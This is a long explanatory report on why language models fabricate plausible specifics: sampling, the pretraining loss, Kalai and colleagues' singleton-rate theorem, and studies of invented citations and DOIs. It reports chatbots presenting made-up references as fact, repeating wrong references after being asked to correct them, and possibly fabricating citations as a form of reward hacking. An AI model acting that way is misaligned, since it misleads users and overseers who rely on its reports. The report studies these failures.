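# Why language models fabricate data that fits a pattern, and when they check it

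## How a language model produces text, and what counts as a fabrication

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, a half-written letter or a table with a gap in it, the program computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, picks one, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are language models with further training in conversation. Their output is fluent and often right, but it sometimes includes references, figures, names or whole datasets that look right and correspond to nothing real.

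Emsley (2023) described an early case in *ChatGPT*, an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia*. Emsley asked ChatGPT for literature on antipsychotic drugs and the thalamus, a brain region, and received five references, which included established researchers and reputable journals. The first was a real study, but on another subject. Searches in PubMed and Google Scholar found no trace of three of the other four, and the DOI numbers, which identify published articles, led to unrelated papers. When Emsley told ChatGPT to check one of the wrong references, it apologized and gave a second wrong reference, and on the next attempt a third. Models have improved since then. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 makes significantly fewer such errors, but that they still occur.

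### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which *Truth Serum* (2022) describes as words or parts of words. For any stretch of text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model's output at each step is this whole list of probabilities. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the example of "The food was", after which a model could give high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland".

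A separate step then picks one token. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives two ways to do this: take the most probable token, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The random draw is called sampling. A setting called temperature, which divides the scores before softmax, controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the most probable token is always chosen, and higher values give more varied text. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position, so every later token depends on the ones already chosen.

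### The two stages of training

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model from 2019, had about 8 million web documents. Every position in every document serves as a small exercise: the model produces its probabilities, the document supplies the token that really came next, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that this token becomes more probable. The penalty for one token, called the loss, is

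loss = −log p(next token | preceding text)

where the bar means "given". With natural logarithms, a token that had a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, one that had 0.01 costs 4.61, and one that the model gave with certainty costs nothing. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Minimising the sum of these losses is therefore the same as making the training text as a whole as probable as possible, which is how *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) defines the objective.

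During training, the preceding text always comes from the real document, even where the model would have produced different text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) contrasts this with ordinary use, in which the model continues from its own earlier output.

Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. As Hanada points out, it may continue a question with more questions. Post-training makes it more useful. In instruction fine-tuning, developers train the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Accuracy affects the scores only as far as the people or programs assigning them can detect it, so a wrong answer that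 looks convincing may score well. After post-training, the model still produces text one token at a time from a list of probabilities.

### What the loss leaves out

The formula contains a probability and the token that came next, but no term for truth. OpenAI notes that pretraining attaches no "true/false" labels to statements and that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. At each point in a document, the training step lowers the score of every token other than the one that came next, in proportion to the probability the model had given it, whether that token would have completed a true sentence or a false one. Perfect training would not change this, because the best possible solution, as *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* notes, is the distribution of the training text itself. If a tenth of the documents that continue a certain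 passage continue it with an error, a perfect model that samples from its probabilities will also continue it with an error a tenth of the time.

Pretraining has some connection with truth, because true statements are often easier to predict than false ones and the loss favours whatever helps prediction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a toy case. Each text makes two statements, and each statement pairs a subject with an attribute. With probability ρ both statements are true; otherwise both attributes are drawn at random from a list of |A| possibilities. A model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of text can give the true attribute in the second statement a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|. With ρ at 0.5 and a hundred possible attributes, that probability is 0.505, which gives a loss of 0.68 on truthful texts. If the model has memorised the facts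 and also has information about whether the text is truthful, that loss falls to zero. The training objective can therefore favour an internal record of truthfulness, even though it has no term for truth.

Experiments have also shown the effect, though weakly. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would put 50% of the probability on the correct solution. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, put 59.0% on the correct solution, and the three smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and models of all sizes showed no preference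 for the truth. The share fell below 50% because the wrong answers were slightly shorter. The models did favor the correct solution over one false rule that was constructed differently, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. These models are tiny compared with commercial ones and the texts are artificial, so I would not apply the percentages to a chatbot.

Neither effect helps with a fact that the model never learned. A record that the text is truthful raises the probability of the right attribute only if the model has learned which attribute is right.

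*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the errors to fitting the model to the distribution of language, which would produce some errors even if the training text had none. The paper rejects the explanation that producing text one word at a time is to blame because it can lead a model into a sentence it has no means of finishing correctly. It points out that people also produce one word at a time.

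### An empty cell

The following example is illustrative: the towns, the populations and the probabilities are all made up.

| Town | Census year | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Cross | 2011 | 4,812 |
| Alder Cross | 2021 | 5,140 |
| Brennick | 2011 | 3,365 |
| Brennick | 2021 | 3,602 |
| Corran Mill | 2011 | 3,954 |
| Corran Mill | 2021 | |

Suppose a model has to continue the text at the last cell and has learned nothing about Corran Mill. The column doesn't contain the actual figure, but it narrows down what a plausible one would be. Every entry is a digit, a comma and three more digits, and all of them lie between 3,000 and 5,200. The other two towns grew by about 7% in ten years, which would put Corran Mill near 4,230.

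Suppose the model gives the first token these probabilities: 0.80 for "4", 0.12 for "3", 0.06 for the other digits together, 0.01 for "unknown" and 0.01 for everything else. "Unknown" gets a low probability because of pretraining. Population columns in published tables mostly contain figures, and a model that put 0.80 on "unknown" and 0.01 on "4" would have a loss of 4.61 instead of 0.22 each time a figure beginning with 4 appeared.

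After "4" and the comma, the probability spreads over hundreds of three-digit endings. Suppose the most likely ending, "230", has a probability of 0.01. If the comma is certain, the complete entry "4,230" has a probability of 0.80 × 0.01, or 0.008, which is less than the 0.01 for "unknown". Yet sampling yields a number about 98 times in 100, because the 0.80 for "4" at the first step includes the probabilities of all the numbers that begin with "4". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the chance of "unknown" from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 6,500, and a program that always takes the most probable token never writes it.

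If Corran Mill's population had appeared often enough in the training text, the probabilities would have clustered around the true figure, and the same procedure would have filled the cell correctly. A reader who sees only the finished table cannot tell whether the model learned the figure or fabricated it.

Real models also produce answers that have the right form but the wrong content. Hanada reproduces some answers from GPT-2, which had no special training in answering questions. When asked for the largest US state by land mass, it answered California, with a probability of 59.2%. When asked who played John Connor in the original *Terminator*, it answered Arnold Schwarzenegger, who played a different character in the film. It answered only about 4% of the whole test correctly, but its wrong answers still tended to be of the right kind, such as the wrong state or the wrong person.

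Much later models behave similarly when they lack the relevant information. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. It returned 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are well-formed dates, but all are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, three chatbots each gave a different title, year and university. ChatGPT's title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", reads like that of a real dissertation.

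### What counts as a fabrication

In this report, a fabrication is specific content that a model presents as fact without support in the prompt, a tool's output or anything the model learned. The invented population is a fabrication, but "Probably a little over 4,000, if the town grew like its neighbours" is not, because it is presented as an estimate and based on the table.

A statement counts as a fabrication if the model had no support for it, whether or not it is true. A model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, but the correct guess is as unsupported as the wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues mention two definitions of hallucination, as plausible falsehood and as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their result covers both because they assume the training data contain no errors. Real training data do contain errors, so an output can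 be grounded in the data but false, and the two definitions would classify it differently.

"Anything the model learned" has to include skills as well as sentences. *Innovation* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a fact is a statement that the source of the training documents can produce, and a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. That definition is convenient for proofs, but in everyday use it would count a correct sum as a hallucination if nobody had written it down before. Including skills makes it harder to tell inference from invention, and outsiders can seldom inspect what a commercial model learned. In practice, investigators mostly check something simpler, such as whether the cited article exists.

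Several other kinds of false or invented text fall outside the definition:

- A falsehood repeated from the training text has support, only bad support. Krestnikov cites TruthfulQA, a test on which models reproduced falsehoods common among people. Better training text would help here, whereas it cannot supply a population figure that nobody recorded.
- In a reasoning slip, the model has the material and handles it wrongly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word was there in the prompt. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey, likewise keep a miscalculated 5 + 5 × 5 apart from what they call factual fabrication, such as naming one Sarah Collins as the first person to travel to Mars.
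- Fiction that a user asked for makes no claim to be fact. The same invented town becomes a fabrication once it turns up in a report as a real place.
- A lie needs an intention to mislead. Nothing in the empty-cell example calls for one, and a false figure alone is no evidence of it.

### The dispute over names

Most papers use the term "hallucination" for fabrication. Emsley calls this a misnomer, since hallucinations are false perceptions, and a model that makes up a reference has not misperceived anything. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) objects that the label is a judgement people make afterwards, and that "there is no algorithm for truth" to separate one output from another. The first point is fair, but the second goes too far, because Kalai and colleagues cite work in which signals in a model's internal activity predict whether its answer is accurate.

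"Confabulation" also has defenders. *Confabulation* (2024) quotes a clinical definition, a disorder in which a patient generates a false memory without meaning to deceive, and argues that this is closer to what language models do. The lack of intent does fit, but the word has since acquired a narrower technical meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for errors that persist no matter what one changes when running the model, and uses "semantic illusion" for errors that occur even though the model has the relevant information.

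Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, prefer "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for truth. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which does not, and hold that chatbot output is at least soft bullshit. The soft kind departs from Frankfurt's account in the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, where the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about what he is doing. A reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that a language model is not an agent. "Bullshit" also covers a chatbot's true statements, so the term doesn't distinguish an invented reference from the real ones in a list. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words because,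 they argue, none of these mental metaphors gives a better understanding of the mistakes.

"Fabrication" describes what was produced without implying a particular state of mind. In research, it means making up data or results, a definition Emsley takes from the US Office of Research Integrity. Applied to people, it is an accusation of misconduct, so Emsley suggests "confabulation" to anyone who assumes no malice. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a medical review, uses "fabrication" for the creation of sources, data, documents or testimonies that do not exist, and adds that this implies no human-like intent to deceive. "Hallucination" is still the right word for the results of studies that measured hallucination. A hallucination rate is not a fabrication rate, because those studies often count miscounted letters and repeated myths too.

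## Why error-free training text still leads to false specifics

A model trained on text with no errors will usually still write some falsehoods. It would write none if it matched the distribution of that text exactly, but no developer has enough text for an exact match, and a model with an inexact match usually gives some probability to sentences it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of fact, a model that fits the text well but not exactly will make errors at a rate one can calculate. Their preprint dates from September 2025, and *Nature* published a version in 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

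### From writing text to judging it

Every plausible string, meaning a piece of text such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1", belongs either to V, the valid strings, or to E, the errors. Let p be the distribution of the training text and p̂ ("p-hat") the distribution that the base model has learned. If the training text is error-free, p gives E zero probability. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is the share of errors in text sampled from the model.

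A model that always writes "I don't know" has an err of zero, and so does one that recites random documents from its clean training text. Both would have a very high loss on new text, so the proof has to use the quality of the fit.

Kalai and colleagues bring in a second task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A program receives a string and has to label it as valid or as an error. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, and the other half are random members of E, all equally likely. Any language model can serve as such a program under a simple rule: label a string valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and label it an error otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of test strings that this rule labels wrongly, then

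err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ is the absolute difference between the total probability of the strings above the threshold under the model and their total probability under the training distribution.

The inequality can be derived in a few lines. The rule misclassifies valid strings below the threshold and errors above it. Each half of the test has a weight of one half, so 2·err_iiv equals the probability under p of the valid strings below the threshold, plus the fraction of E above it. The model gives each error above the threshold a probability of more than 1/|E|, so that fraction is at most the model's total probability on those errors. The probability under p of the valid strings below the threshold differs by at most δ from the model's total probability on all strings below the threshold.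 Within that total, valid strings have at most 1/|E| each, and so at most |V|/|E| together, and the rest belongs to errors. Adding these bounds gives 2·err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the same inequality rearranged.

Suppose each sentence in a body of text states the birthday of one of a hundred people, who all come up equally often. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays. It has learned only the names of the other 20 people, so it spreads each person's probability of 0.01 evenly over 365 dates. The set of errors, E, has 100 × 364 = 36,400 members, which puts the threshold at 0.00002747. Each date for an unknown person has a probability of 0.00002740, just below the threshold, so the rule labels all of these dates as errors, including the 20 true ones. Those 20 make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so 2·err_iiv is 0.20. |V|/|E| is about 0.003. Only the 80 known birthdays are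 above the threshold, and their total probability is 0.80 under both distributions, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

### Why δ is small after pretraining

The model in this example could avoid nearly all its errors by writing only about the 80 people whose birthdays it has learned. Those birthdays would then have a total probability of 1 under the model and 0.80 in the text, which would make δ 0.20 and bring the bound below zero.

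The training loss penalizes a model for avoiding errors by stating only the birthdays it knows. Suppose the model shifted partly in that direction and put 98% of its probability on known birthdays. Its error rate would fall from about 20% to 2%. But the other 20 people would still make up a fifth of new text of this kind, and the model would give them a tenth of the probability it did before. The average loss per sentence would therefore rise by 0.30.

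Kalai and colleagues show this in general. They multiply the probability of every string above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, some other s gives a lower loss, so the model is not at a minimum. A model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with a small δ.

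The argument concerns the loss on text in general. A model trained repeatedly on the same documents could lower its loss on them by memorizing them, and δ could then grow. A small δ is also a weak requirement, because a model that knows nothing and gives every plausible string the same probability has a δ of zero.

δ measures calibration at a single threshold. The evidence that base models are calibrated includes OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model's stated probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and matched less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, caution that a multiple-choice test measures something other than calibration in free text, so the GPT-4 results support a small δ only indirectly.

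### Spelling and birthdays

When δ and |V|/|E| are both small, the error rate depends on how hard it is to tell valid strings from errors. Almost every document contains evidence about spelling, and a model trained on enough of them easily separates "Greetings. How can I help?" from "Greatings. How kan eye help?". For such strings err_iiv is close to zero, so the bound does not imply mistakes, and base models do spell well.

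A model can learn from other people's birthdays that a birthday consists of a month and a day and that no month has 32 days. This narrows the possible answers to 365, but nothing else in the text favours one of them over another. The model therefore learns the form of the answer but not which answer is right, as with the population of Corran Mill.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives a proof of this intuition. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the true date had no influence on the model, so it can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. A rule that labels all 365 dates valid is wrong about every false date, while a rule that labels them all errors is wrong only about the true one. Both rules, and any mixture of them, have an expected error rate of one half in the Is-It-Valid task. Doubling that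 rate gives one, so 2·err_iiv is at least about as large as the share of the text that concerns facts the model has never seen.

A model can also make errors on learnable patterns if it is badly suited to them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction for both and cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A better model can fix this problem, but it still cannot learn a birthday that is missing from its training text.

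### The singleton rate

Nobody can count the facts missing from a training set, but an estimator that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 approximates the chance that the next example will contain one. The estimate is the share of training examples whose content appears exactly once. For instance, a training set might have ten examples, seven about Einstein's birthday and one each about three other people. If we treat any one of the ten as arriving after the other nine, it is about somebody new only if it is one of those three. The estimated chance that the next example will be about somebody new is therefore 3 in 10.

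This share is the singleton rate, sr. Because it counts examples rather than facts, it is 30% for the list, even though three of the four people (75%) are singletons. The theorem's error rate is weighted the same way, so well-known people count for more in both.

The theorem applies to what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Each question, or prompt, has one right answer, drawn at random from a fixed list and independently of all the others. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". Whatever the learning method, with a probability of at least 99%,

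err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt. The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The √N term allows for unlucky samples, in which the singleton rate is a poor estimate of the share of unseen facts. The supplement to the *Nature* version derives this term as 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the permitted chance of failure. When γ is 1%, this rounds up to the preprint's expression.

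A birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, and 2/364 is 0.0055. With a million examples, the allowance is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 0.118. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.118, or 7.7%. With a hundred million examples, the allowance falls to 0.0146 and the bound rises to 18.0%.

| Training examples | Allowance for sampling | Lower bound on errors | Error rate a calibrated model can achieve |
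|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none | at most 24.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8% | 7.7% | at most 21.2% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5% | 18.0% | at most 20.1% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.2% | 19.3% | at most 20.0% |

The theorem guarantees nothing below about 330,000 examples, but this is a limit of the proof. A model trained on less data may well make just as many errors. The 20% is an illustration from Kalai and colleagues, not a measurement of any training set.

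The last column comes from the other half of the theorem, under which some efficient method yields a calibrated model with an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N. The method used in the proof memorises every answer in the training data. For a prompt whose answer it has not seen, it abstains at the same rate as the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. Since it can detect every missing answer, it could avoid all errors by abstaining in those cases. It guesses because admissions of ignorance are rare in the training text, which is also why "unknown" was so improbable in the Corran Mill table. Better detection of missing facts would therefore not be enough to stop a base model from making them up.

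### The 2024 result and the case of references

The theorem extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, who called singletons "monofacts". Their model had no prompts and no "I don't know". It assumed clean training text, at most one arbitrary fact per document, many more possible falsehoods than facts, and regularity, meaning that after training all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. With 99% probability,

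hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300·|facts|/|possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents. For birthdays this bound is useless. There is one true date for every 364 false ones, and 300/364 is already 0.82. It works for facts with far more ways to be wrong, such as who ate what, where, when and why. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about one Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If half of all such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

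Few references to publications should appear only once in a large training set, because authors list their papers on CVs, institutions list them on web pages, and several indexes list them too. Kalai and Vempala conclude that it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent references. The references to nonexistent papers that Emsley received therefore need another explanation. One that Kalai and Vempala suggest is limited capacity, since a model has to use its parameters for much more than article titles.

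### Experiments on singletons and calibration

Miao and Kearns (2025) ran what they describe as the first empirical test of the link in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They took film facts from the database IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and repeated them unevenly to produce training sets with different singleton rates. They then trained a bigram model, which chooses each entry based only on the one before it, on each set of 10,000 statements. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

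A rate of 50% is well below the singleton rate. The theorem allows this if miscalibration is large enough, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not try to test the inequality strictly, because the size of each effect varied with the model and the data. Their result supports the direction of the relationship but provides little evidence about the exact bound.

They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on synthetic biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer false statements. To test the effect of calibration separately, they kept the singleton rate at 27.65% and deliberately made the smallest T5 model overconfident by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. False statements fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy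 on direct questions stayed about the same. As in the hundred-birthdays example, the model shifts probability towards facts it knows well and produces fewer of the others.

The 40% should not be taken as typical. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, the same late repetition increased false statements. Repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8 to 10%, and repetition at both ends did not help any of the four models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start inserting the repeated facts where they don't belong. The journal's two reviewers share the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, who proposed the theory, so the test was not wholly independent of them.

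### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala titled their paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a broader claim that does not depend on calibration. They define hallucination as any inconsistency between a model's output and a computable function that gives the right answers. Using results from learning theory, they show that no language model can learn every computable function, and conclude that any model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

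Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give a short proof that, for some task, every model is wrong at least once. They number all possible models and all possible inputs, then define the right answer to input 0 as something other than model 0's output, the right answer to input 1 as something other than model 1's output, and so on. Each model is then wrong on the input that shares its number. They add a theorem based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case, so a model that always answers yes or no will be wrong in infinitely many cases.

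Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable by describing a simple program that never hallucinates. It uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator to give answers such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it responds "I don't know" to anything else. Kalai and Vempala had already written that their own result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

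The two sides mostly use different definitions of hallucination. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination because it is inconsistent with the right answer. Mohsin and colleagues' halting theorem permits only the outputs 0 and 1, and they describe a refusal as a sign of incompleteness rather than hallucination. These proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, but they show that fabrication is inevitable only if abstaining counts as fabricating.

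A model can make infinitely many errors and still have a negligible error rate. Suppose input number k comes up with probability 1/2^k, and a model is wrong on every thousandth input. It makes infinitely many errors, but their total probability is less than 1 in 10^300. Suzuki, He, Tian and Wang take a similar position in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), and deny in the subtitle that "innate" inevitability can explain the practical problems.

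Still, hardly anyone would want to use the program with the database, because people want assistants to handle questions that nobody has written down before. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on this difficulty by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues. It shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The proofs don't establish how many correct answers a model has to give up to avoid the false ones, which is what matters in practice.

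### How much depends on the assumptions

The assumption of clean data is the least troubling. It is meant to show that errors arise even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the text contains falsehoods, which is reasonable, though the proof does not cover that case. More text may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many datasets, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once no matter how large the dataset grows. Developers also remove duplicates before training, which can reduce a repeated fact to a single appearance.

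A more serious problem is that the Is-It-Valid task uses uniformly random errors. The inequality holds whatever errors a model makes, but random errors can make the bound very weak. In the example of the hundred people, suppose the text reveals the birth month of the 20 whose birthdays the model doesn't know. With 30 days to a month, the model now spreads its probability for each of those people over 30 dates, and each date's probability is above the threshold. Most random errors fall in other months, so the rule identifies them easily. The bound drops from 19.7% to 1.3%, although the model still gets 19.3% of its statements wrong. If only dates in the right month count as plausible for those 20 people, the version of the theorem that includes prompts gives a bound of 16.6%. A low bound is therefore not evidence of a low error rate, and the bound depends on which statements count as plausible.

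The singleton theorem also assumes that the right answers follow no pattern. Real facts often follow one in part, as the populations of neighbouring towns do, and a model that learns the pattern will guess correctly more often than the theorem assumes. The theorem gives no useful bound for yes-or-no questions, because with only one wrong answer the term 2/min|E_c| equals 2. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

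The pretraining loss gives a reason to expect a small δ in base models, but chatbots also go through post-training, which has other goals and may make δ large. If it does, the theorem sets no minimum on errors. The theorem can therefore explain how false specifics get into a model, but not why so many remain after post-training, which is partly meant to remove them. Kalai and colleagues attribute their persistence to the way benchmarks score answers.

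## How a pattern in the prompt shapes what is invented

The theorem about birthdays treats a false detail as drawn from a fixed list of possible answers. In ordinary use, that list depends on the text before the answer. A four-digit number is likely after a column of town populations, and a twentieth reference is likely after nineteen numbered ones. Chatbot users write much of this text, and how they word a request can change how much a model invents.

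### Continuing a pattern

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers that contain components called attention heads. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of induction heads, which continue sequences that have already appeared in the text.

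The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head, gives a high weight to any earlier token whose record matches the current token, and makes that earlier token more likely to come next. For example, if a document has mentioned "Corran Mill" once and "Corran" appears again, the record attached to "Mill" matches "Corran", so "Mill" becomes more likely. This works even for a name that never occurred in training.

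Exact copying would put 5,140 or 3,602, the other towns' figures for 2021, into Corran Mill's empty cell. But Olsson and colleagues also found heads that match tokens by similarity, and a looser match could reproduce the kind of entry without the exact digits. When they disabled induction heads in small models, the models made much less use of earlier text. Their evidence for large models was only correlational. The study did not deal with fabrication, so it is an inference that these heads play a role in inventing figures or references.

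The broader ability, called in-context learning, lets a model pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work that describes this as inference about what kind of text the prompt belongs to. The model's prediction is then an average of the predictions for each possible kind, weighted by how probable that kind is given the prompt.

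Such inference could discourage abstention. Suppose a model considers two kinds of table equally likely, one with a figure in every cell and one in which a tenth of the cells read "unknown". The chance that the first cell reads "unknown" is then 5%. Each figure the model sees makes the full kind more likely, so after 20 figures the probability of the other kind is 0.9²⁰/(1 + 0.9²⁰), or 11%, and the chance that the next cell reads "unknown" is 1.1%. A single "unknown" among the examples would rule out the full kind and raise that chance to 10%. Examples with no abstentions should therefore increase fabrication, but this too is an inference from how models handle context, not an experimental result.

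### A fabricated reference, part by part

Suppose a user asks for a paper on using an app to treat body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. The model has not learned of any such paper, but its training lets it fill in every part of a reference.

The most probable authors are the people whose names most often appeared near the disorder's name in the training text, and these tend to be prolific researchers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this bias in references to nonexistent papers. Listed authors who could be matched to real researchers in the field had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those on comparable real references. Other names seem to be invented, since the listed authors were 22.2% less likely to match any researcher's profile.

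The title of an invented reference can take most of its words from the user's request and add a stock phrase such as "a randomized controlled trial". The journal is even easier to supply, because a field has a limited number of journals and their names recur throughout the training text. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short papers on 42 topics, with 636 references in all. GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the invented references always named real journals.

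The DOI comes last, and only part of it follows a pattern. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) has the DOI 10.2196/80371, and another article from the same publisher has 10.2196/53164. A model can learn the publisher's prefix because it recurs across articles, but the digits after the slash are arbitrary, so the model can't infer them from a pattern. Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews in June 2025 and checked all 176 references. GPT-4o had made up 35 of them and attached a DOI to 33 of those. Twenty-one of the DOIs led to unrelated articles, probably because a made-up number in the right range often belongs to some other paper, and the remaining 12 did not work.

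The arbitrary numbers were also the weak point in the 141 references to real papers:

| Part of the reference | Share with an error |
|---|---|
| Author list | 14.9% |
| Journal | 15.2% |
| Title | 15.6% |
| Year | 23.4% |
| Issue | 27.9% |
| Page range | 29.8% |
| Volume | 30.0% |
| DOI | 37.8% |

The rates for authors and titles are low partly because Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real only if both closely matched a publication. They did not require the journal to match, but GPT-4o still got it right far more often than the volume or the DOI.

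Each token depends on the ones before it, so the parts of an invented reference also fit one another. A physics journal, for example, is unlikely to follow a psychiatric title. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of references for neurocritical care, describes many of the fabricated ones as structurally complete and impossible to tell from real ones without a database search. On average, though, fabricated references do differ from real ones. Zhao and colleagues found that their last author, who is the senior researcher in many fields, was less reliably senior to the first. Reproducing that convention requires information about the people as well as the format.

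### Asking for references

Models rarely give references unless asked. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models questions with and without a request for references. The 3,030 answers given without the request contained no formal citations, while the other 12,120 contained 69,557. Naser concludes that requests for references induce fabrication. That is true of citations, but an answer without references can still include invented figures or names.

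Naser classed 41.7% of the citations as hallucinated, which overstates how many the models made up. More than half of this group had narrowly missed the threshold for a match with a real paper. Naser had another language model search the web for 75 of these near misses, and it judged 71 to be real. Without the near misses, the hallucinated share falls to 17.4%.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, ran a stricter experiment on 900 questions about law, science and medicine, some with well-known sources, some with obscure ones and some with none. Naboulsi changed only the prompt and compared base models with their post-trained versions. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained versions. Across twelve versions, the effect of the request was 47.8 percentage points greater after post-training than before. A control prompt that called for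 an answer of similar length without requesting citations had a smaller effect. The difference between the two prompts was 28.4 points with a corrected procedure for checking references and 12.6 points with the preregistered one.

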